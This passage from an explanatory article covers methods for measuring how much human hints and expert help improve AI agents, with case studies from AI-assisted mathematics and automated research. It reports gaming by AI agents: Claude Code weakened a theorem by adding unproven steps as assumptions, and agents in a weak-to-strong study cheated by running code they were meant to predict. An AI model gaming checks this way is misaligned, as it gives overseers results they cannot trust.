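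The hints very likely helped, since people wrote them for that purpose, but the experiment is too small to show by how much. If we assume two losses each, the usual 95% interval is about −4 to 25 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 0 to 30 points for Opus 5.5.

To calculate such an interval for n tasks, the tester first finds the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the gap:

standard error = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² ÷ n) ÷ n

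The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Three versions of the imaginary 100-program test, all with a gap of 15 points, show how much the hidden losses matter:

| Gained | Lost | Hint gap | 95% interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 points | 8 to 22 | below 0.001 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 points | 6 to 24 | 0.004 |
| 35 | 20 | 15 points | 1 to 29 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the interval just excludes zero although the exact p-value is above 0.05. The interval formula is an approximation that works best with many tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that such error bars are usually far too narrow for small, specialized tests, and its title sets the limit at a few hundred data points. Below that, the exact test is safer.

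If the tester had used 100 programs for the unhinted runs and a different 100 for the hinted ones, the standard error would have been about 7 points instead of the 4.8 in the middle row, because one set might have been easier than the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it needs no extra runs.

### How many tasks a firm result needs

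A tester can estimate the necessary number of tasks before starting. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of how well systems route requests in twelve languages, gives a rule for paired comparisons. If the result changes on a share d of n tasks, the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 3.42 × √(d/n), using a strict p-value threshold of 0.01. By the same calculation, the multiplier is 2.80 for the usual threshold of 0.05. Rearranged, this gives:

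number of tasks ≈ 7.84 × d ÷ gap²

The share d must include chance flips. If 5% of tasks flip each way by chance, as in the puzzle experiment, then a true gap of 10 points means about 15% of tasks are gains and 5% are losses, so d is 20%.

| True hint gap | Share of tasks that change | Tasks needed, threshold 0.05 | Tasks needed, threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15% | 470 | 700 |
| 10 points | 20% | 160 | 235 |
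| 15 points | 25% | 90 | 130 |
| 20 points | 30% | 60 | 90 |

A tester needs roughly 160 to 235 tasks, at one run per condition, to reliably detect a gap of about 10 points. With 40 tasks, the tester can reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more.

Showing that one model has a larger gap than another is much harder, because both gaps are uncertain and the difference between them is usually smaller than either gap. Separating a gap of 10 points from one of 15 takes about 1,400 tasks by the same arithmetic, if the chance variation in the two gaps is unrelated. Sharma and colleagues' results are far from enough to show that Opus 5.5 depends on hints more than GPT-6.1 Sol does.

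Ordinary leaderboards have this problem too. The top five systems in *PolyRoute* differ by at most 2.8 points, but its 322-item main test can resolve only differences of about 3.6 points or more. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that 11 of 40 rankings on a well-known leaderboard were unresolved. It also warns that a common shortcut for planning paired tests gives half the necessary sample size when two scores are close, and that widely used planning tools make the same error.

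### More tasks or more runs

Writing 160 good hints takes a long time, so the tester may prefer to run fewer tasks several times each. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from which questions were sampled. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, so the tester still needs more tasks to reduce data noise.

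Prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when researchers compare models on the same questions. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference of about 11 points, and a paired comparison can detect about 8. A paired comparison that averages over many answers per problem can detect 2 to 4 points. Hint tests may gain less from repeated runs, because a hint can help a great deal on one task and not at all on another, and repeated runs don't reduce that data noise.

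Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question instead of one then reduce the variance of the model's score (the square of its standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of repeats needed, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

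The tester must average the runs for each task before calculating the uncertainty. Suppose the model repairs a program in one of five unhinted runs and four of five hinted ones. That program contributes one gap of 60 percentage points, and the standard error comes from how much such gaps vary between programs. Treating the runs as five separate programs would make the result look too certain. *AgentRewind* (2026) tests a way for agents to recover from mistakes. In one comparison, its system succeeded on 69 runs where the alternative failed, and the reverse happened on 6. The paper still bases its conclusions on whole tasks, because the test on individual runs found significant differences too easily.

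Groups of similar tasks cause the same problem. If 20 of the 100 broken programs fail because one supplier changed its date format, knowing about that change is enough to fix them all, so they are closer to one task than to twenty. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. A tester can resample whole groups or use only one program for each underlying fault.

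### Estimating success that almost never happens

None of these calculations work well if the model almost never succeeds alone. This is common in tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether an agent could set up copies of itself on other computers. In these tests, even a success rate of one in a thousand would matter. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced two ways to estimate such rates, one of which converts the amount of human help into a probability.

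The milestone method divides a task into steps, starts the model at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. It uses no hints in the usual sense. Suppose a task has two steps and the model passes each 5% of the time, so its overall success rate is 0.25%. A tester who ran the whole task 100 times would have a 78% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 runs of each step, the tester would see about five successes per step and could estimate the overall rate as 5% × 5% = 0.25%.

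Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, so they could check the estimates against 100 full runs. The estimates were good when a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, as it usually does in practice, the true success rate fell outside the stated range for seven of the ten tasks, and the method generally underestimated it. Models had often reached the answer without passing every milestone.

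The method can also give estimates that are too high, because a clean starting point is itself a kind of help. An agent working alone has to build on its own earlier work, including its mistakes. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of about 41% (0.8⁴) for completing all four, but the agent might do so only 10% of the time if its early changes cause trouble later. The paper also cites a test of linked software bugs, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. A hint gap measured from prepared starting points could miss the help an agent needs to recover from its own mistakes.

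If a model fails every run at every milestone, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on its chance of success. Phuong and colleagues recorded ten failures at each of four milestones on one task, for two Gemini models. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what such a record would guarantee, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, then with 97.5% confidence its chance of finishing within 185 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. The calculation assumes that nothing in the agent's history, including guidance from a user, raises its success rate at any step above the level in the test. A useful hint could therefore invalidate a guarantee based on runs without hints.

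### Expert help bits

The other method, which Phuong and colleagues used when a model could not pass a milestone, is expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, it proposes several next steps, and the software ranks them from most to least probable according to the model. A person reads down the list and picks the first step that would make progress. Picking item i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) expert help bits:

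| Item the person picks | Cost in bits | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 1/12 |
| 16 | 8.09 | 1/272 |

The probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1 over an endless list, so the formula is an advance guess about where the first useful step will be. The tester estimates the chance that the model would complete the task alone by multiplying the probabilities, which equals 2 to the power of minus the total bits. If a person picks items 1, 3 and 2 in a three-step task, the total is about 7.2 bits and the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144.

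The flaw is that even the easiest step adds one bit. Suppose a task has ten steps, and every proposal for every step is fine. The person always picks the first item, the total is ten bits, and the estimated success rate is 1 in 1,024 for a model that would almost never fail. Højmark and colleagues use this to show that no other conversion from bits to success rates can work either. Anyone can add trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task until it has as many bits as a very hard one, even though the two tasks have very different success rates.

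Statisticians would treat this as importance sampling, which means sampling the cases of interest more often and then correcting for it. Each choice should get a weight equal to its probability under the model divided by its probability under the expert's selection. The weight should be close to 1 for a step on which almost every proposal helps, but the bit formula never gives a weight above 1/2.

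The same researchers proposed a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. The expert counts how many of the proposed steps would make progress, then picks the best one to continue from. If 12 of 16 proposals are useful, that step contributes about 12/16 to the product, and a step on which all 16 are useful contributes about 1. These are the results for all ten tasks:

| Task | Actual, final answer correct | Actual, every milestone also correct | Milestone estimate | Estimate from help bits | Expert Completion Ratio |
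|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Debugging program | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.364 | 0.050 | 0.298 |
| Marathon pace | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.000 | 0.082 |
| Collatz sequence | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.666 | 0.138 | 0.648 |
| Secret Santa | 0.480 | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.017 | 0.364 |
| Scavenger hunt | 0.790 | 0.460 | 0.392 | 0.004 | 0.367 |
| Food sales | 0.950 | 0.730 | 0.769 | 0.055 | 0.696 |
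| Fibonacci square | 0.290 | 0.270 | 0.248 | 0.017 | 0.366 |
| Freon volume | 0.910 | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.002 | 0.239 |
| Double then double | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.004 | 0.984 |

In the debugging task, which is typical, the model's rate of passing every milestone was 0.300, while the estimate from help bits was 0.050. The flaw is clearest in "Double then double", because the model only has to keep doubling a number. The task has eight milestones, and counting one bit of help for each gives 1/256, or 0.004, which matches the estimate in the table. The help-bit figures came from only three expert-guided runs per task. Højmark and colleagues also left failed runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates, yet the estimates were still far too low.

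The estimates from help bits differed from the rates of correct final answers by 55 percentage points on average, those from the Expert Completion Ratio by 20 and those from the milestone method by 14. The Expert Completion Ratio is clearly better than help bits, but it was off by 67 points on the freon task. Its estimates are pushed up because later steps start from a position that an expert chose. They are also pushed down because the multiplication assumes that any unhelpful step ends in failure, although real agents often recover. The expert also has to judge every proposal instead of stopping at the first good one.

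Later work still counts bits but changes how many each answer adds. In the method of Wen and colleagues, described earlier, an answer adds −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model itself assigned to it. Ten steps at 99% each would add about 0.15 bits in total and imply a success rate of about 90%, so trivial steps no longer ruin the estimate.

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing methods from the study of rare events in physics and engineering, and researchers have begun to apply such methods to language models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics to find and measure unlikely outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. This resembles the milestone method, but the algorithm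 sets the intermediate levels as it runs. The paper estimates how likely a model is to enter certain internal states, so its method can't yet replace testing an agent on a long task.

### Separating ability from benefit

A gap mixes how well a hint works with how much room there was for improvement. Educational testers have a tool that can separate them. Item response theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, added a term for benefit from help. In simplified form:

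chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty + g × benefit)

Here g is 0 without help and 1 with help, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a hint has a benefit of 1.5. When ability minus difficulty is −1, the hint raises the chance of success from 27% to 62%, a gap of 35 points. When the difference is 3, the same benefit raises the chance from 95% to 99%, a gap of only 4 points.

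The two hypothetical models from the start of this section look more alike on this scale. The benefit is 0.98 for the model that goes from 20% to 40% and 0.89 for the one that goes from 70% to 85%. Most of the disagreement between the measures came from the models' different starting success rates.

Cui and Sachan fitted a richer version, in which ability and benefit each consist of 32 numbers that interact with the content of a question. They used eight Llama models from Meta, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 6,703 questions about the opinion a text expresses. The help was eight worked examples, chosen to make the correct answer as likely as possible. This is more than a hint, and choosing them this way requires knowing the answer. A practical method that chose similar examples scored about 20 points lower on average.

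The fitted model then predicted results on questions it had not seen. For mathematics with help, its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for a version without the benefit term. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. For the opinion questions with help, the AUC was only 0.66, compared with 0.61 without the term. Some of the improvement may come from the data rather than the formula, because Cui and Sachan trained the simpler version only on unaided answers.

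In mathematics, the models tended to benefit more from hints on questions they were already closer to solving, but on the opinion questions they benefited more on the ones they found hardest. A tester therefore can't work out the benefit of hints from the baseline alone, or assume that it will carry over from one kind of work to another. The models also differed in which questions they needed help with. On average, two models shared 84% of the mathematics problems they could solve alone (as a share of the smaller set), compared with 58% of those they could solve only with help.

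The categories that Cui and Sachan fitted don't account for examples that make a model do worse. Because they wanted to study ideal help, they count a question as solved alone even if the model gets it wrong with examples. With the practical method, some models lost up to 14% of the mathematics problems and 18% of the opinion questions this way, and Llama-3-70B lost more than it gained. A tester who adapts the formula to hints should allow the benefit to be negative.

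Cui and Sachan also used the predictions to decide when to help, giving a model worked examples only if it seemed likely to fail alone and succeed with them. For six of the eight models, some setting of this rule matched or beat the accuracy of always giving examples, while using less input. These models are now old, and worked examples take only computing time. For hints, the same rule could save a programmer from writing advice for repairs the model would make without it or fail even with it.

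## Measuring expert help in real research projects

A research team proves a theorem or finishes a study only once, and the experts who help the model don't follow a script. There is no run without hints to compare the result with, and it is hard to get one afterwards. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) calls research problems "single use" because an agent with internet access can look up any solution already posted online.

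The team can still record what people contributed, work out what each contribution did and, if the budget allows, rerun part of the project without it. Most published projects do only the first of these, and their records tend to have gaps.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Feng, Trinh and colleagues built Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes a proof, then checks and revises it until it passes the agent's own checker or the agent reaches a limit. In February 2026 they proposed labelling every AI-assisted result in mathematics with a letter for the AI's share of the work and a number for the result's importance.

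| Letter | Meaning | Example from Aletheia's results |
|---|---|---|
| H | Primarily human: the AI's contributions are minor | A bound used in a paper on decision-making algorithms |
| C | Collaboration: people and AI both contribute something essential | A paper on interacting particles, for which Aletheia outlined the main argument and two mathematicians worked out the proof |
| A | Essentially autonomous: the AI produces the core mathematics without essential human help | A paper calculating eigenweights, certain constants in arithmetic geometry |

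The numbers run from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. All three examples score 2, which covers most of what professional mathematicians publish.

The letters depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The algorithms paper gets an H partly because its authors "could have supplied" the AI's contributions themselves. But several of the mathematicians had tried to find a bound, and Aletheia's was better than any of theirs. They might have matched it with more time, but nobody tested this. The word "essential" in the definition of A has the same weakness, because applying it means estimating the unhinted baseline.

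An interaction card lists, in order, what people asked or did and what the model returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The eigenweights card has three human entries, each a request for the eigenweights of a different family of groups. Aletheia solved all three, and the card shows that nobody suggested a method.

The card doesn't show where the question came from. The mathematicians tried Aletheia on the general problem because a model had solved a special case of it on an internal test. That testing effort covered many other research problems, and the models made no progress alone on most of them. The card for the particle paper also leaves out that the mathematicians gave the same request to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful.

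Picking out the good answers can take a lot of work. In December 2025 Aletheia's developers ran it on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, and mathematicians could mark 200 of them right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. Four of the 13 were new, and two of those solved only part of a problem. Feng, Trinh and colleagues classify these results as autonomous because people corrected only minor inaccuracies. That classification is reasonable for the mathematics, but a card for one of the successes would look the same whether Aletheia had got 13 or all 200 right.

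### The card for First Proof

First Proof was a set of ten research questions that mathematicians had answered, but whose answers they had not yet published. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the answers eight days later. Because outsiders picked the questions, Aletheia's developers couldn't choose ones that suited it.

The card in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows almost no human input. Somebody pasted in each question word for word, Aletheia answered, and another model, given a fixed prompt, checked the answer and wrote it up. Nobody followed up with Aletheia, even to clarify a step. According to the majority of experts, Aletheia solved six of the ten questions.

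The team ran two versions of Aletheia and chose a preferred answer to each question, a choice that "admittedly draws upon our own expertise". One version was right on four questions and the other on five. Both were right on the same three, and on three more only one of them was. Choosing between the versions by coin toss would have given 3 + 3 × ½ = 4.5 correct answers on average. The team's choices gave six, so their expert judgment on those last three questions added 1.5 to the score. The card doesn't list these choices.

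Feng, Jung and colleagues warn that letting experts pick the best of many attempts could give a huge advantage. They also discuss a harder case, in which a reviewer asks the model to explain a technical point and the model then fills the gap in its proof. They lean towards calling that autonomous if the transcript is public and the question contains no mathematical ideas, but they add that it takes an expert to know which point to ask about. By the standard used earlier for hints, the question counts as help because the reviewer has shown the model where its proof is weak.

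Human selection can also replace computing. Two researchers solved the tenth question by sampling a publicly available Gemini model and combining its best outputs. They used much less computing than Aletheia had used to reach an equally good bound. A card that lists the human inputs but not the computing budget would not show this tradeoff.

Results are hard to compare without a card. Experts regard an internal OpenAI model's answers to five First Proof questions as correct. But according to Feng, Trinh and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged guiding the model and didn't disclose how. The difference between six correct answers and five is therefore little evidence of which system needed less help.

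*A First Proof Sprint* (2026) instead published one person's attempt as an annotated dialogue with the turning points marked. Near the start, the person suggested trying one question with an ordinary version of Claude. They began with the tenth question as a warm-up and had a solution within half an hour. The suggestion contains no mathematics, but choosing an easy question first and deciding to continue are human contributions that a card would probably leave out.

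### Why counting messages misleads

In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, Ilin (2026) describes supervising AI tools for ten days, without writing any code, while they produced a computer-checked proof in Lean of a theorem in plasma physics. The theorem says that a plasma, or electrically charged gas, that has settled into a steady state must be uniform, with no electric field and a constant magnetic field. Gemini wrote the proof, and Claude Code translated it into more than 10,000 lines of Lean with help from a specialized prover.

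Of the nine recent formalization projects that Ilin compares, only this one published its full logs. Even so, the paper gives two different counts of the human messages:

| Place in the paper | Human prompts | Model's turns | Turns per human prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 229 | 27,186 | 119 |
| Chart of activity by hour | 836, plus 210 automated | 27,197 | 33 |

The lower count leaves out bare commands and messages that only resumed a session, which probably explains much of the difference. By either count, the human seems to have contributed very little, sending between 1% and 3% as many messages as the model. But Ilin spent about 50 hours supervising, or 13 minutes for each of the 229 prompts, so most of the human effort went into watching and reading.

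Ilin reports that the most important breakthroughs came in sessions with direct human guidance. An automated loop also ran 122 times, often overnight. It was good at tidying the code and collecting finished pieces of the proof, but the agent often got stuck retrying a failed approach. This suggests that the guidance helped but doesn't prove it, because Ilin may have been present for the parts that mattered most, and nobody reran those parts without guidance.

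A few of the messages mattered far more than the rest. When Claude Code found a step hard to prove, it tended to add the step to the theorem's assumptions. Lean accepts this because a theorem with more assumptions can still be valid, but the theorem is weaker. In the extreme case, an agent could "prove" anything by assuming it. By the fourth day, the theorem had 42 assumptions. Ilin objected several times and then added a rule against this to the agent's standing instructions, and the final version has 12. A message count gives each of those objections the same weight as "yes, go on", and it gives the standing instruction no weight in later sessions, although the agent read it there too.

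Other help occurred outside the conversation with Claude Code. Ilin opened by asking Gemini whether the plasma had to have a particular velocity distribution called a global Maxwellian. This was correct, so a person supplied the central conjecture. After Ilin announced the finished proof, Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Lean's mathematical library, checked only one line and found that one symbol made the theorem assume much smoother functions than Ilin had intended. Neither Ilin nor the agent had noticed the mistake in ten days.

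A better way to judge a message is to go back to the moment before somebody sent it and see what the model does without it. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) does something similar with records of proofs that people formalized together. It restores a project to an earlier point, asks a model to take the next step, and compares that step with what people did. Definitions containing an explicit marker for a missing proof made up 59–92% of the definitions changed by the three models it tested, but only 19% of those changed by people.

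With a log like Ilin's, a tester could run the agent several times from the point where a message was sent, both with and without that message. If the agent drops the unnecessary assumption either way, the objection added little. This measures a hint gap at a single point in a real project without needing a second expert. It works best for messages with a quick, visible effect, since replaying ten days of work many times would take a lot of time and compute.

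### A project that lists each intervention

Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to study attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text. They asked how many heads a very simple model needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of a string of bits. Their October 2026 paper lists the human interventions stage by stage, which makes it easier to compare with the plasma project:

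| Kind of human input | Plasma project | Attention-heads project |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ilin posed the conjecture | The researchers wrote the problem, a precise model to study and criteria for a complete answer |
| Persistence | Ilin designed the automated loop | The researchers adapted search instructions from an OpenAI prompt, because earlier runs had stopped too soon |
| Mathematical direction | Ilin rejected false paths and offered intuition when the agent was stuck | None in the main run, then a request for a counterexample |
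| Checking | Ilin checked the theorem's statement, and an outside expert found an error in it | The researchers checked that the Lean statements matched the intended claims |
| Selection | Ilin decided which assumptions could stay | The researchers chose which theorems to keep |

The main run lasted about nine and a half hours. The agent made 949 tool calls and received no human message between the first prompt and its answer, which contained the paper's central theorems. A message count would treat this as one human input, although the prompt took considerable effort to write and named the kinds of progress the researchers would accept, including lower bounds, comparisons with established measures of complexity and exact results for natural families of functions. The agent's main results were of these kinds. The prompt didn't reveal the theorems, but it resembles the lowest rung of a hint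 ladder.

Viswanathan and colleagues also disclose that an earlier run had already found the results. The run they describe had no access to the earlier one, but they knew from it that the question could be answered in this form. A team starting on a new problem would not know this.

The most interesting human input was a one-line goal that the researchers later gave to a fresh agent. One of the theorems is that the number of heads is never smaller than a quantity called the threshold degree, and the goal was to find a function for which the two numbers differ. Nobody had told the earlier agent to find such a function, and the autonomous runs produced none. The fresh agent found an example with 128 bits in under seven minutes, and further requests brought this down to ten bits.

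This is close to a natural experiment on a minimal hint. A single line specifying what to look for, but not how to find it, led to a result that many hours of work had not produced. The comparison is confounded, however, because the second agent ran at a higher reasoning setting and could concentrate on one question, while the first had a whole theory to develop. Rerunning the second agent with a goal such as "extend these results" would show how much the researchers' line contributed.

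### What is public about the proofs of autumn 2026

Much less information is available about human input to the largest results of the autumn. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's claim that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. If so, people gave almost no help while the agents worked.

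People may still have helped beforehand. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the prompt and a summary of the model's attempts are available for only ten of the proofs. For the other 362 results, a reader can't tell whether the prompt held only the problem or also suggested an approach. The attention-heads project shows how much a single prompt can contain. Leech and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was roughly 9%. Knowing this rate is as useful as having a card, because it shows that somebody or something had to separate the successes from many more failures.

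*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote of discovering November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls starting the search in an easier area of mathematics and steering it towards one that might allow two ideas to combine. By the same account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end of the proof. On the scale proposed with Aletheia, the proof would probably be a C4, a landmark result to which both sides contributed something essential.

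Such an account is valuable because it records who had which idea, which a count of messages can't show. But it comes from one participant, after the proof had worked. It doesn't show whether Claude would have found the right setting alone, or how many of Alpöge's other suggestions didn't help. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional paper. Lean can confirm that every step follows, but not who thought of it.

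Human help that came before the project is even harder to count. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach a solution that the company announced in September. Awan also asks how far a result that builds on earlier human research counts as an AI discovery. The baseline for measuring hint dependence should include the published literature, because the next agent will have it too, but not unpublished advice from the people who wrote it.

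### Running a second team without the help

Measuring what difference people's actions made requires a comparison, not just a log of what they did. The comparison can be small. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), seven people each translated six proofs into Lean, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of a correct translation by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 50. The study measured how much AI helps people, but the same design can also measure how much experts help an AI agent. The agent could work on six parts of a project, three with an expert available and three without.

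The best example with agents comes from Anthropic, which ran two teams on the same research problem and gave only one of them a human starting point. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, score each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

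The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and a new method gets the student to 75%. The PGR is then (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75. PGR has the same form as the share of failures rescued, with the teacher's score as the baseline.

Each team had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments, share findings on a forum and submit methods for scoring. Agents in the undirected team got no direction, while each agent in the directed team got a different, deliberately vague one, such as using tools to look inside the model or reweighting the training data.

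| Who did the research | PGR on judging chat replies | Range of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Two human researchers, seven days | 0.23 | Four methods from earlier work |
| Nine undirected agents | Almost triple the human score, so a little under 0.69 | Soon narrowed to a few approaches |
| Nine directed agents | 0.97 | Stayed varied |

The directed team also improved much faster, reaching 0.97 within five days with 800 hours of agents' time and about $18,000. A few words per agent therefore raised the final score by nearly 0.3, a very large gain for so little human effort.

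To measure variety, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, then calculated the entropy of the agents' choices at each point. Entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 bits if they all work on different ones. If six work on one family and three on another, it is about 0.9 bits. The undirected agents soon converged on families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, while the directed team did not.

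The directions may have helped because they differed from one another rather than because they were good. If so, randomly chosen topics would do nearly as well, and the experts' judgment contributed little beyond making sure that the agents didn't all start in the same place. A third team with random directions would settle this. Without one, the result is stronger evidence that spreading agents out helps than that human insight does.

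The size of the effect is also uncertain because the agents in each team shared their findings. One lucky discovery could have spread through a whole team, so the comparison is between two teams, not eighteen independent agents.

More detailed guidance did worse. Progress was much slower when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, because the pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches and many ideas that sounded good failed in practice. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, making a plan, writing the code, running a quick test and then training in full. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that agents left alone would first test an idea with a small experiment and commit to a large training run only if it looked promising. These findings come from development runs rather than a full comparison, so they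 are less certain than the result about directions.

On ASI-Bench, by contrast, detailed procedures helped, but they contained much of each task's solution. Anthropic's workflow was only a general recipe for doing research. It could make the agents less flexible by fixing when they did things, and it contained no information about the problem to make up for that.

The comparison also leaves out people's work in checking for cheating. Some agents, for instance, ran code to see whether it worked when they were supposed to predict this from the weak teacher's labels. None of the researchers had foreseen the cheating, but they detected it and disqualified the entries. Without that work, a high PGR would have meant much less for either team.

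### Five minutes of steering

A smaller test suggests that the timing of a remark can matter more than its content. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a Claude Opus 4.7 agent that tried to improve the training of a small language model. Prolific recruits people for research studies and to rate AI outputs, so it has a commercial interest in finding that agents need human input.

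The agent worked alone for eight hours and made 50 attempts, five of which failed before they began. Its score was the share of held-out pairs of answers on which the trained model leaned towards the preferred answer. The untrained model scores 0.500 by definition, and the agent ended at 0.492, slightly worse than no training. A researcher then opened a new session with the same model and asked it to review all the experiments and suggest something nobody had tried. Within minutes it proposed two changes, which together scored 0.628. The model's own follow-up scored 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on this.

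Prolific also collected 1,507 judgments from 305 people who compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the two steered versions to the untrained model 66% and 60% of the time. The two versions the agent produced alone won only about 52% of the time, which could be chance. The version that scored 0.628 did better with people overall than the one that scored 0.648, so the score was an imperfect guide to quality.

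The researcher's request contained no information about the problem. The agent had mentioned one of the two winning changes, a training method called LoRA that needs less compute, in its notes on the tenth experiment, but never tried it in the next 40. The request is a clear case of a hint that gets a model to use an ability it already had.

This doesn't show that a person was needed. The request was an empty prompt, in the terms used for controlled tests, and a timer could have sent it after every ten experiments. Prolific suggests building such check-ins into the software. The new session also gave the model a fresh start and an overview of all the results, either of which might have been enough. Prolific acknowledges that this was a single run on one task and that it didn't test which features of the conversation mattered.

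### Feedback that the agents could not use

Agents can also get many comments and gain little from them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

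They recorded three human interventions during the runs:

- They fixed a bug in the agent's software.
- They extended the deadline by 24 hours, after the agents had submitted drafts that they themselves rated too weak to accept.
- They asked for a more readable rewrite.

None of these contained ideas about the research question, so the study is a good approximation of how agents do real research without hints. The agents did almost all the engineering alone, including running hundreds of experiments. But the experts scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Both models are now several months old, and newer ones may do better.

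The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers and received plenty of criticism. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later named, such as the use of a few hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink the experiments. They had dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and changed direction little after that, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

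This makes it less likely that the agents failed for lack of information about what was wrong. Kirgis and colleagues think that the agents had trouble setting priorities, because the reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones and the agents gave them all similar weight. An expert might have fixed this with one sentence, such as "Your examples are hand-picked, so start again with real data." Or the agents might have responded to that sentence by adding another caveat. No group of agents in the study received such a sentence, so the results don't show which would have happened. Researchers could find out by copying each agent's project at the moment of its first bad review and sending the sentence to only half of the copies.

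## Deciding whether the gap measures human oversight

The best argument for the hint gap is that it compares what happened with what would have happened without the person. Most of what organisations report about oversight lacks this comparison. A company might say that a senior engineer supervises its agent, spends 30 hours a week on the job and approves 400 actions. All of this could be true even if the engineer clicked "approve" on everything and the agent would have done the same 400 things unsupervised.

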